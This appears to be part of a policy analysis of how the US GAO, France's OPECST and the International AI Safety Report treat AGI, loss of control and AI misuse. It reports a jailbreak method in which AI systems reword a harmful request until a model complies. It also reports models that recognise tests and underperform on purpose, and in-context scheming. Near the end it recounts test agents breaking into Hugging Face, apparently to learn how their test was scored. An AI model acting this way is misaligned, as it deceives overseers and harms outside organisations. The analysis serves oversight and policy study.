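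Still, GAO followed up on this sentence more than it had on "autonomous replication" a year earlier. It asks policymakers how to evaluate agents before they go into use and what monitoring could detect unintended consequences, and it points out that many existing tests are unsuitable because they ignore how an agent interacts with other systems. The misuses it mentions are disinformation, cyberattacks and invasions of privacy. It also reassures readers that current agents serve specific purposes, citing a study in which the best one finished only about 30 per cent of software tasks on its own. GAO gives neither the study's name nor its year, although such figures go out of date within months.

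In fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, GAO published a spotlight on misuse, *Malicious Use of Generative AI*. It explains how attackers get around a model's safeguards. One method uses two or more AI systems that keep rewording a harmful request and judging the results until the target model complies. As evidence that such techniques are mature, GAO cites researchers who claimed to have broken a new system's safeguards one day after its release and obtained instructions for an incendiary weapon. Firebombs kill people, but they fall far short of mass harm, and instructions for them were available long before chatbots. The speed is more worrying, since it would matter just as much if the model knew something more dangerous. GAO closes by asking what actions would mitigate malicious use as agencies and businesses build generative AI into their systems.

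GAO published its framework for assessing American competitiveness in AI on 21 May 2026, after Congress asked how the United States compares with other nations. The framework groups the relevant factors into science and technology, human capital, governance and the economy. It gives analysts a procedure for choosing an outcome to measure, picking indicators, analysing the data and developing policy options. GAO writes in the summary that, to be competitive, the country needs to consider risks of AI deployment "such as job dislocation and increased energy consumption". The summary does not mention AGI, superintelligence, catastrophe, loss of control or misuse.

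The framework for ranking countries counts risk because it might slow the country down, an approach that suits a shortage of electricity better than an AI system nobody can correct. An analyst could use safety testing as an indicator under governance. But if a race makes catastrophe more likely, a higher score for the United States could also mean more danger, a possibility the four pillars do not cover.

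### Why the last question got lost

GAO's rules on evidence seem to explain why it avoided the subject of extinction in 2023. Its quality framework for technology assessments requires staff to obtain "sufficient and appropriate evidence to meet our stated objectives" and to discuss the limits of their work. There was not sufficient evidence about extinction at the time, and GAO's reputation as an auditor depends on findings that can be checked.

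GAO also had poor evidence on generative AI's environmental effects, but it covered them anyway. Companies generally did not report how much energy and water the technology used, estimates of water use were scarce, and GAO could not say what share of data centres' electricity went to generative AI. GAO described the gap and offered better data collection and reporting by industry as an option for closing it. It could have done the same for autonomous replication by setting out which developers test for it, what they publish and what a duty to report results would cost. GAO's standard of evidence was lower still in its spotlights, which cite a test and a study without naming them, and an unnamed organisation's forecast that agents may make at least 15 per cent of day-to-day work decisions by 2028.

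The rule also applies only to "stated objectives", and under GAO's design handbook, staff first discuss the scope with the requesting members. The evidence rules therefore explain GAO's cautious verbs and its refusal to judge companies' claims once a subject is an objective, but they do not determine which subjects become objectives.

Congress's requests explain much of that. The reports on training, the environment and federal agencies closely follow the senators' letter, and GAO wrote the competitiveness framework because someone in Congress asked for it. The requests don't explain what happened to the one question about extinction, which the senators asked explicitly.

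The senators' question about what increasingly powerful AI might one day do probably dropped out when GAO turned the letter's thirteen questions into a few studies. Each study covered something GAO's staff could examine directly, such as a set of companies, an environmental footprint or a list of agencies. Auditors work this way, and the method suits most of the letter. But staff could not examine possible future AI directly, and the question overlapped with all the others, so it was easy to lose. The senators had made this easier by offering to adjust the study's parameters. They may have agreed to drop the question, and Markey's reaction in 2025 fits that, but GAO does not publish those conversations.

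GAO also advises Congress outside its published reports. *Science and Technology* (2025) reports more than 90 quick consultations with members in 2024, some answered in as little as 24 hours. Members could have raised loss of control in these consultations without leaving any public record.

### What Congress heard from others

On 25 March 2025, while GAO was finishing its April assessment, Jim Mitre of RAND, a non-profit research institute that has long worked on defence, testified about AGI to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Mitre (2025) opens *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* by asking what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top one per cent of human programmers.

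His first two problems concern military power. Whoever gets AGI first might gain a "wonder weapon", such as the ability to cripple an enemy's networks in a single strike, and armies that adopt AGI widely might upset the balance between states. AGI might also act as a "malicious mentor" that guides non-experts through building dangerous weapons. It might become autonomous enough to count as an independent actor, able to "break out of the box" and operate across the internet. The race to build AGI might also set off a conflict.

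Mitre's brief remarks to senators covered AGI, loss of control and misuse for mass harm, and tied each to a decision the government might face. He gave no probabilities in them and did not define AGI. He asked for contingency plans, including one for loss of control. Such a plan is worth having even when nobody can say how likely the event is, provided it takes few resources. He also wanted officials to look for routes to a wonder weapon, which is in tension with his warning about a race, because that sort of search would speed the race up.

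On 18 September, eight days after GAO's spotlight on agents, about 80 people, including the Democratic representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, met in the Capitol to discuss AGI and global risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises the meeting. The participants found the term AGI too vague to plan with and preferred to define it by what a system can do. One speaker proposed defining it as general cognitive labour limited only by computing power, and another as a system that can "automate the process of automation" by speeding up AI research itself. Some participants expected AGI within the decade, others in ten or twenty years, and a few thought the idea too incoherent or too remote to deserve legislators' attention.

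Their account of loss of control is fuller than anything in GAO's publications. A system that pursues a goal for a long time with little supervision may fail through sustained behaviour, including deception or avoiding shutdown, that people struggle to detect or reverse. Computing environments that outsiders cannot audit make this worse. The federation drew six policy options from the day, including independent government testing of advanced models, a channel for developers to report incidents, and a coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. Participants called such measures "no-regrets" because they would be useful whether or not AGI arrived soon. That is probably true of testing and incident reporting, but a new federal hub would need money and authority that a sceptic could well regret giving it.

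The report is more useful as a list of ideas than as evidence. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, was the federation's partner and paid for the event, so broad agreement among participants gives a legislator little evidence of opinion elsewhere. Because the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, readers cannot tell who made which claim. The editing was also careless, because the page headed "About this report" describes a different event, a June 2025 roundtable on AI and biology. GAO is not much better on attribution, since it also writes "according to an expert", but it chose its companies by a stated criterion and sent its October 2024 draft to outside specialists for comment.

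Members of Congress also received research directly. According to the published record of one U.S. House hearing in the Congress that began in 2025, Representative Perry submitted *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, a report by Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Scheming here means that a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from people. The record also includes a trade council's article about Arizona's technology sector and statements from security companies. Anyone may enter documents like these, and nobody has to check them, whereas checking such material is the purpose of a technology assessment.

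The Congressional Research Service (CRS) could also have done some of this work. On 9 June 2023, four days before GAO's first spotlight, it issued a brief introducing members of Congress to generative AI. Judging fairly how CRS has handled extreme risk would require searching its later reports for "artificial general intelligence", "frontier", "existential" and "loss of control".

In summer 2026, AI agents attacked outside organisations. If these incidents have changed what members of Congress want from GAO, their request letters will show it first. GAO took a year to publish its first report in response to the senators' request and 22 months to publish the one on human effects, so even if members made a new request in July 2026, GAO would be unlikely to publish a full assessment before the middle of 2027.

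## France: the 2024 parliamentary report and the 2026 hearing

In July 2023 the leaderships of both French chambers asked OPECST to study the latest developments in AI. The office chose four rapporteurs from four political groups, one of whom lost her seat in the July 2024 elections. The other three, the deputy Alexandre Sabatou and the senators Patrick Chaize and Corinne Narassiguin, signed the report that November. *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) has twelve pages on AGI, the singularity and existential risk.

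The report's summary has one paragraph on AGI and catastrophic risk. In it, Sabatou and colleagues call AGI an uncertain hypothesis whose scientific foundations, such as scaling laws, remain fragile. They contrast Elon Musk, who fears for humanity and wants people to merge with machines to keep up, with Yann LeCun, who thinks current AI lacks common sense and real autonomy. A member of parliament who read only this paragraph would think the dispute was between a businessman and a scientist. But the rapporteurs had also interviewed Yoshua Bengio, who takes the risk seriously and whom they describe in the full text as the most cited AI researcher in the world.

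### How the rapporteurs rank the danger

The rapporteurs define AGI as a system able to perform any human cognitive task. They say such a system might then surpass people in all their abilities, and they call this the singularity. De Ganay and Gillot had used that word in 2017 for the passage from weak to strong AI. The rapporteurs consider AGI possible but far from certain, the singularity less probable than AGI, and an existential risk arising from the singularity less probable still.

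The ranking is sound if each event requires the one before it, but it doesn't show how likely any of them is. If AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving, and each of the two later steps then has a 50 per cent chance, the final risk is 20 per cent. The same ranking would hold if the final risk were one in a million, and a legislature would want to know which figure was closer. The ranking also assumes that danger begins only once machines outperform people at everything. A system that only matched skilled people at planning and hacking, but ran in thousands of copies, might escape control sooner.

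The rapporteurs contradict themselves on when AGI might arrive. They write that no rational analysis supports the predictions by Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the inventor Ray Kurzweil of AGI in the short or medium term, but in the same paragraph they call it possible in the medium or long term. On the next page they write that the scaling hypothesis makes AGI fairly likely.

### The scaling argument

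Scaling laws began as measurements. Researchers train a series of similar language models, each with more computing power than the last, and record how badly each one predicts the next word in text it has not seen. The error falls along a smooth curve, roughly

L(C) = L<sub>0</sub> + a × C<sup>−b</sup>

Here C is the computing power used in training and L is the prediction error. L<sub>0</sub> is the error that no model could remove, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit the constants a and b to their results. Since b is small, error falls predictably but slowly as computing power grows. If b were 0.05, ten times the computing power would remove about 11 per cent of the avoidable error, and removing 11 per cent of the remainder would take another tenfold increase. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), whose *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*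 the rapporteurs cite, found that developers should enlarge the model and its training data in about equal proportion.

Predicting AGI from this curve also assumes that developers can keep adding chips, electricity and data for long enough, and that smaller prediction errors will keep turning into useful abilities until the model can do everything people can. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, showed the rapporteurs a projection to 2032 of the computing power behind future language models. The projection allowed for the difficulty of building the infrastructure. The rapporteurs accepted that AGI was plausible if the pace continued. They also quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who argued in 2014 that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does.

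The rapporteurs also had reasons for doubt. LeCun and the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Oren Etzioni had warned for years that this kind of system would hit a wall. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz said in the summer of 2024 that it had begun to. On 9 November 2024 *The Information*, a technology news site, cited OpenAI employees who expected the company's next model to improve much less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Altman answered five days later that there was no wall. The computer scientist Gérard Berry told the rapporteurs that AGI reminded him of perfect electricity storage, which people keep hoping for and never get.

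Much of this evidence came from unnamed employees or from people with money at stake, and the newest was two weeks old when OPECST voted. The rapporteurs concluded that scaling laws are a conjecture rather than laws. That is a fair description of extrapolating the curve, but not of the curve itself, which researchers had measured many times. The difference matters to legislators because the curve could continue but become too expensive to be useful, or it could flatten while developers found another way to improve their models.

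### Three camps

The rapporteurs sort opinion about AGI and existential risk into three camps.

| Camp | Whom the rapporteurs place in it | What its members want | The rapporteurs' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-pessimists | Nick Bostrom, Musk, Max Tegmark, Campos, the essayist Laurent Alexandre | A pause in AI research, or enhanced humans who can keep up with machines | Rests on transhumanist beliefs and lacks a scientific basis |
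| Moderate pessimists | Bengio | Preventive measures, since nobody knows whether AGI will come | Better founded, but still assumes an existential risk |
| Techno-optimists | LeCun | Continued development, with practical rules for present problems | Best suited to realistic political action |

The rapporteurs suspect that the first camp often uses alarm to promote transhumanism. They have a good case against Musk, who signed the call for a pause while building a rival to OpenAI and promotes brain implants as a way for people to compete with AI. But they extend the suspicion to others without such evidence. Campos told them that AI would probably cause his death. His fear may be exaggerated, but they give no evidence that he wants to enhance people.

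The sorting is also inconsistent. The rapporteurs treat calling for a pause as a mark of techno-pessimists. They name Bengio among the signatories of the March 2023 letter, which called for one, but four pages later they present him as the leading moderate.

A two-page box traces transhumanism from Dante to the eight levels of consciousness proposed by the psychedelic writer Timothy Leary. The argument that humans could lose control of AI gets much less attention. The rapporteurs quote the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who warn that with superintelligence the wrong hands might belong to the technology itself, but they never answer this warning. The closest they come is to say that pessimists treat machines too much like people. But as Häggström had explained to the European Parliament in 2017, the concern that an AI planner might resist correction does not depend on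 it having human feelings.

The chapter does not mention the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 or Geoffrey Hinton. The rapporteurs do quote Dan Hendrycks, director of the centre that published the statement, on how good GPT-4 is at mathematics. They also incorrectly state that Kurzweil ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The chapter describes a test by Anthropic in which its model Claude 3 remarked, unprompted, that it was probably being tested. The rapporteurs took this as a possible sign of machines thinking about their own thinking, and so as a milestone on the way to AGI. The remark deserved more thought for a more practical reason, which is that if a model can tell a test from ordinary use, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

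The rapporteurs weighed evidence for and against AGI and judged it possible but not near. They called existential risk very hypothetical and came close to setting it aside, but thought specialists' worries justified examining the arguments.

### Misuse and the eighteen recommendations

The section on misuse covers more modest threats than the large-scale attacks named in its heading. The rapporteurs reproduce a classification by Google researchers of the ways people abuse generative AI, such as impersonation, fake accounts, forged documents and sexual images of real people. They then summarise a guide from ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which covers leaks of confidential data, malicious code in AI-written software, and attackers who use an AI system to reach a company's internal messages.

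These dangers are real, and most of them concern harm to an organisation that uses AI. The rapporteurs do not ask how many people an attack could hurt. They also do not mention biological or chemical weapons in these pages, so the section does not cover misuse for mass harm. The closest they come is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which could help thieves mount more effective attacks.

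Sabatou presented the eighteen recommendations to the office on 28 November 2024. According to the minutes, OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024), five were for the AI summit that France would host the following February. The rest concerned national policy: an independent French or European AI industry, training for all ages, social dialogue about work, support for public research, and copyright reform. None addresses AGI, loss of control or misuse for mass harm. A few could be adapted to these risks, such as the proposals to put the United Nations in charge of world AI governance and to revive Confiance.ai, a low-cost programme in which companies and academics had worked on trustworthy AI for fields such as energy and defence. By contrast, De Ganay and Gillot had earlier asked for "red buttons" to switch off AI systems in an emergency.

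The first recommendation is that governments give up the exclusive focus on risk that had prevailed since the Bletchley summit. Daniel Salmon, a Green senator, objected that this could look like sweeping the risks under the carpet, but he voted for the text, which the ten members present adopted unanimously.

In the debate before the vote, the deputy Joël Bruneau observed that people have always kept control of their tools, and asked whether something that might command itself was still a tool. Narassiguin replied that it was, for now. She said that existential risk attracts a lot of attention, but she thought other risks were more urgent. She also said that a human in the loop should serve as a safeguard. That safeguard works only if the human notices a problem in time and can still act on it, a difficulty the roboticist Raja Chatila had raised with OPECST in 2017.

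Narassiguin also dismissed a moratorium as illusory, because any company on the planet can invest in AI. But Sabatou had just told the meeting that Musk's company had a computer with 100,000 of Nvidia's leading chips and planned to double that number, while France's Jean-Zay supercomputer would have 1,456 after its extension. This suggests that few can afford to train the largest models. If so, there are few to regulate. Narassiguin's objection to binding rules in general, that China and the United States have conflicting interests, is a stronger argument against a pause. Salmon pointed to genetics as a field where countries had imposed limits.

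### What happened to the plateau

Less than two years later, some of this can be checked. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, then gives the same tasks to models and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at three and a half minutes for GPT-4, the model in several of the rapporteurs' examples; 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025; and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Since 2024 the figure had doubled about every 89 days, compared with roughly every seven months over the whole period since 2019.

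A model with a horizon of 320 minutes fails half the time on tasks of that length, and the test tasks are tidier than most jobs, with a clear goal and a result that someone can check. The horizon therefore does not mean that the model can stand in for an employee for most of a day. The estimates also depend on METR's statistical method, and a change to it in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's current tasks cannot give reliable readings beyond that point. So the results show fast progress up to the spring of 2026 but little about the pace since.

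Results in mathematics support the same conclusion. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent. The two scores come from different versions of the set, because Epoch corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems in between. The errors may have lowered the first score, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

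Other benchmarks have become less reliable. In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, and found that leading models had been trained on some of its problems. Most of the 138 problems it examined also had tests that rejected correct answers, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A high score on a well-known test can therefore overstate a model's ability, and scores can stop rising even while models are still improving.

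By the autumn of 2026, these measurements did not show the plateau that the rapporteurs had thought probable. The rapporteurs may still have been partly right about its cause, if making models bigger was yielding smaller gains. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and much of the later progress came from that approach. Sabatou had said at the adoption debate that better architectures and algorithms might make up for a slowdown. The measurements cannot show whether AGI is near, because the rapporteurs' definition covers any cognitive task and these tests cover the kind that is easy to mark. But they make it harder to maintain that no rational analysis could support a medium-term date for AGI.

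### The hearing of 2 April 2026

OPECST returned to the subject in a morning hearing, recorded in *Audition publique sur « Où va l'IA ? »* (2026). Stéphane Piednoir, the senator who chairs the office, began by saying that some developments were arriving faster than its members had imagined. Sabatou then told the first panel that most tests showed exponential progress and asked whether it would slow and reach a ceiling. He recalled that in 2024 LeCun had compared the field to people who keep digging and will end up hitting granite, while Bengio had thought that AGI could come very quickly. The 2024 chapter had presented Bengio only as agnostic about AGI.

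None of the four panellists answered yes or no. Patrick Pérez, who runs the French AI laboratory Kyutai, said that in a year language models had gone from something like primary-school level to university level in certain fields. He credited this to models breaking hard questions into simpler ones before answering and calling on outside tools, including other AI systems. He added that AI increasingly helps to train AI, by producing and checking training data and by passing what a large model has learned to a smaller one. He hoped that innovations would overcome the obstacle posed by AI's energy use.

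Jean Ponce, a computer vision researcher at the École normale supérieure, held views closer to those of LeCun, with whom he has worked on "world models". These systems learn an abstract picture of their surroundings and use it to predict the effects of actions, so that a robot, for example, can plan a movement. Ponce argued that deep learning owed its success to two inventions, convolutional networks and transformers, and that further progress would require new ones. His argument contradicts the view that scale alone will lead to AGI. He admitted that world models had so far handled only fairly simple robotic tasks.

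Laurent Simon, who holds a chair in trustworthy AI at Bordeaux, declined to make predictions, saying that nobody in 2018 could have foreseen the present. He also denied that "reasoning" models reason. He compared their written reasoning to a novel in which a character spells out his thoughts, and noted that a model can reason wrongly and still reach the right conclusion. Chatila, now on OPECST's scientific council, spoke of an illusion of reasoning. As with Searle's Chinese room in 2017, what people call the process does not change what a system can do. Simon's observation does matter for safety, because people who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning may be reading something that did not produce the answer.

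The philosopher Daniel Andler, also on the scientific council, thought the granite image encouraged false hope. He said people have never got through some layers, either because human intelligence has limits or because the effort was not worth it.

Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, the deputy head for science at Inria, the national computing research institute, said that in mathematics AI had gone from the level of a student to that of a researcher within a year. Some colleagues had told him that proofs which would have taken them weeks now took hours. He said AI agents offered very interesting prospects for automating complex tasks but raised many questions about cybersecurity, loss of control and regulation. He did not elaborate, and no member asked him to. He called the safety evaluation of models a wide-open subject. This work now falls to INESIA, a state institute that brings together Inria, ANSSI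 and two other public bodies.

In 2024 the rapporteurs associated fear of AI mainly with transhumanists. At the 2026 hearing, the scientific director of a national institute, who spent most of his time on maths, software and energy use, listed loss of control as an ordinary research problem. He did so in one sentence, which is not much evidence of a change.

### A safety advocate in the business panel

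The office put its only witness from an AI safety organisation, Arthur Grimonpont of CeSIA, in the second panel, which covered the spread of AI through the economy. CeSIA is a French centre that had helped launch an international call for "red lines" on dangerous AI, whose signatories included twelve Nobel laureates. Because Grimonpont spoke after the first panel, none of its scientists responded to his claims about what models can do.

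Grimonpont went through the four risks that count as systemic under the EU's AI Act. The first was manipulation of information. The second was biological and chemical risk. He said models now have advanced knowledge of virology and laboratory work, so people with fewer resources could develop a pathogen. He added that biosecurity experts had already multiplied their estimate of the probability of an artificial pandemic by five. He named no source, and the increase is an expert judgement rather than an observed rate, which means little without the starting probability. The third risk was that AI might favour attackers over defenders in cyberspace and expose hospitals, transport and power grids.

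For the fourth, he cited the International AI Safety Report on models that recognise a test and deliberately underperform when they judge that a high score could prevent their release. Other models can copy or improve themselves, he said, and researchers have begun to see such behaviour, at least in experiments. The rapporteurs had classed an early case of test recognition, Claude 3's remark, as progress towards AGI, whereas Grimonpont treated such recognition as a reason to distrust the tests.

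Grimonpont also told members that the length of tasks AI can complete had grown from a few minutes to several hours in two years, which is consistent with METR's January figures. He asked for strict application of existing European laws, for public investment in AI to depend on the systems being safe, and for a binding international agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The 2024 recommendations had contained no concrete proposals on extreme risk. The treaty is the hardest of his proposals to picture, because inspectors can look for enriched uranium more easily than for a dangerous ability in software, and he did not explain how anyone would verify compliance.

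Narassiguin concluded from the discussion that existential risks remained very present, but that people had left them somewhat aside to concentrate on shorter-term ones. In 2024 she had argued for putting shorter-term risks first. At the hearing, she next asked about digital sovereignty, and the panel spent most of the remaining time on that, staff training and unauthorised use of AI at work.

Near the end of the hearing, Piednoir recalled a video about the paper-clip factory that had made a strong impression on members when the 2024 report came out. Grimonpont said his centre had co-produced it. Chatila said it showed what a stupid AI can do, and Piednoir agreed that it was a caricature. Steven Pinker had made a similar point in Brussels, where Häggström had already answered it in his account of the factory.

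OPECST adopted no conclusions about AI that morning. Piednoir said that in his view nobody can stop AI, and that parliament should provide guardrails where it can, notably against the plundering of personal data and breaches of copyright, a shorter list than the one Gerbeau and Grimonpont had given him. He thought it would be illusory to want more than that.

Andler, who made the last substantial remarks, was less sure. He warned that when people who know AI and support its development meet, they tend to convince one another that progress is inevitable, and he asked the office to hear dissenting views. He said nobody fully understands how language models work, so nobody knows how they will develop or what all their risks are. OPECST's last 2024 recommendation was that it regularly evaluate the government's AI policy. INESIA is now part of that policy, and members could start by asking what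 it has learned about agents.

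## The International AI Safety Report and how it weighs evidence, 2024 to 2026

The governments at the Bletchley summit asked for a common body of evidence on general-purpose AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce it and gave him a secretariat inside its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests AI models and is now called the AI Security Institute. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the project has a long-term international host.

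The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), published in May 2024, cautioned that research on general-purpose AI was "not yet settled science". The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), was written by 96 experts and published in January 2025. Two short updates followed that autumn because, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. The first, dated 15 October in the Australian government's *First key update* (2025), covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published in November, covered safeguards and risk management. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026.

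The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) requires its writers to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. Because the field moves quickly, the writers may use sources that have not been peer-reviewed if they are of good quality. They may not recommend policies. An advisory panel nominated by governments comments on drafts, and Bengio decides the final wording. Panel members who still disagree can ask for a footnote or an appendix.

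These rules give Yoshua Bengio a great deal of influence, and he is not neutral. He signed both the call for a pause and the statement on extinction. He also founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI without goals of its own, an approach that the 2026 edition lists among possible lines of research. But the contributors hold a range of views. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent sceptic. His regular co-author Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the companies that reviewed the text.

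The 2025 panel included Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 panel has members from 29 countries, including China, but none from the United States, where companies develop most of the leading models.

### Three groups of risk and two ways to lose control

Bengio's team sorts risks by how the harm comes about:

| Group | How the harm arises | Subjects in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
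| Malicious use | Someone uses AI to do damage | Fake content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | The AI fails or behaves in ways nobody intended | Unreliable systems, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Harm follows from wide use across society | Jobs, human autonomy |

The International AI Safety Report's label "systemic risks" can be confusing, because the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most powerful models, including biological weapons and problems of control. The report places those dangers under malicious use and malfunctions.

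The 2025 edition also had chapters on bias, the environment, privacy, copyright and the concentration of the AI market. The 2026 edition narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left the wider effects to others, such as a new scientific panel at the United Nations. Its emphasis is nearly the opposite of that in the parliamentary literature. The 2026 edition has a chapter on loss of control but none on the environment, whereas GAO devoted half of an assessment to the environmental effects of generative AI and published no report on extinction.

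In that chapter, loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people who try to oversee them, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer exercise control, even though no system resists them. A benefits office, for example, might let software decide claims for years, until nobody on staff knows how to check a decision.

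The chapter covers only active loss of control. Passive loss is partly covered under human autonomy, where the evidence concerns people who accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. Some researchers argue that a decline in people's judgement could weaken their oversight of AI in critical sectors, but the International AI Safety Report calls such society-wide effects highly speculative. Parliaments might find passive loss easier to study, because it requires neither AGI nor deceptive machines and assessment offices have looked at automated decisions for years. Passive loss also resembles the second half of Collingridge's dilemma.

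Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for active loss of control. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine control, they must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy them where they can do harm. The last condition depends on how important the surrounding system is, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with full access to a cloud-computing account has many more opportunities to do harm than a customer-service chatbot. This condition is useful to legislators because a rule on AI permissions in a power grid makes sense whichever side is right about future capabilities.

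### Acting too early or too late

The central idea of the International AI Safety Report series is the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change faster than evidence about their effects arrives. Governments that act on thin evidence may lock in useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected when harm comes.

This resembles Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge worried that technology becomes hard to change, and Bengio and colleagues also worry that bad policy does, a concern they share with opponents of regulation.

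The International AI Safety Report gives several reasons why evidence is slow to arrive. Researchers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a given answer, and test results often fail to predict behaviour in use. In one experiment, language models adjusted to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Outsiders also lack information that companies have, such as what data they trained on and how their unreleased models perform. A company that delays a product for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival.

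The dilemma also affects the report itself. Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced results for its model o3, and Bengio added a note acknowledging that o3 had done well on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach until recently. The 2026 edition covers evidence from before December 2025. It reports that the best models have a 50% success rate on software tasks two and a half hours long. METR's January 2026 figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was more than twice that, so the report's figure was already out of date when it was published.

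The evidence dilemma describes the problem well but gives policymakers no rule for deciding how much evidence is enough. This is partly because the International AI Safety Report is barred from making recommendations, though it comes close when it calls contingency planning across several scenarios "essential".

### What AI adds to a biological weapon

To assess misuse, researchers try to measure "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with AI than with a search engine. Uplift is hard to measure for biological weapons because a realistic experiment could break national security laws or the treaty that bans such weapons, and the results might help someone make one. So researchers usually test knowledge on paper or have people try harmless tasks that need similar skills.

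Results on written tests look alarming. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3 outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. Studies of what people can do with AI's help gave weaker and more confusing evidence. Early ones found little or no benefit, but they were small, may have had unrepresentative participants, and tested models that soon became outdated. A later study by Anthropic found that models without safeguards helped substantially with tasks used as proxies for acquiring a weapon.

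In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive proof of danger but could not rule it out. Nordmann had objected that Bostrom put the burden of proof on those who doubted a speculative future. The companies' position is much easier to defend because they put the burden on themselves, for existing products that had already matched experts on many of the available tests.

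A better experiment came out in the same month as the 2026 edition. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models of the time. In the summer of 2025 the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (about 5 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five (nearly 7 per cent) in the other group.

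The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but chance could explain each of these differences. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied novices' success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower success rate with AI) to 2.6.

The trial is decent evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a weapon-maker. It is weak evidence on anything else, because so few people finished that even a doubling of that number would have been hard to detect. It also did not test the possibility, which Bengio and colleagues leave open, that AI mainly makes people with some expertise more efficient. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with the much stronger models of 2026.

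The big companies' precautions also don't cover the specialised AI tools that scientists use for tasks such as designing proteins. These tools are trained on biological data, and many are free to download. A survey cited in the 2026 edition found that only 3 per cent of 375 such tools had any safeguards. A parliament interested in misuse could examine the lack of safeguards on these tools without taking a position on chatbots.

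### Cyberattacks and the AI Security Institute's tests

Evidence on cyberattacks is richer, since attackers leave traces. Bengio and colleagues carefully separate three questions about each type of attack: whether it has increased, whether anyone has confirmed that attackers use AI for it, and how much of the increase AI explains. They report, for example, that identity-based attacks rose by 32 per cent in the first half of 2025, and they think AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing. They judge AI's part in the rise in data thefts to be limited and secondary to other causes. GAO's spotlights mentioned the same threats without separating these questions. The main weakness of the report's evidence is that many of the figures come from security companies, which sell protection against the attacks they count.

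The International AI Safety Report describes an American competition in which an AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a break-in, leaving people to take the critical decisions. The Report adds that nobody had reported an AI system conducting a real attack from start to finish by itself.

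That reassurance lasted about five months, until AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how their test was scored. OpenAI said in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that it realised on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. People then contained the agents, so the episode falls short of loss of control as the International AI Safety Report defines it.

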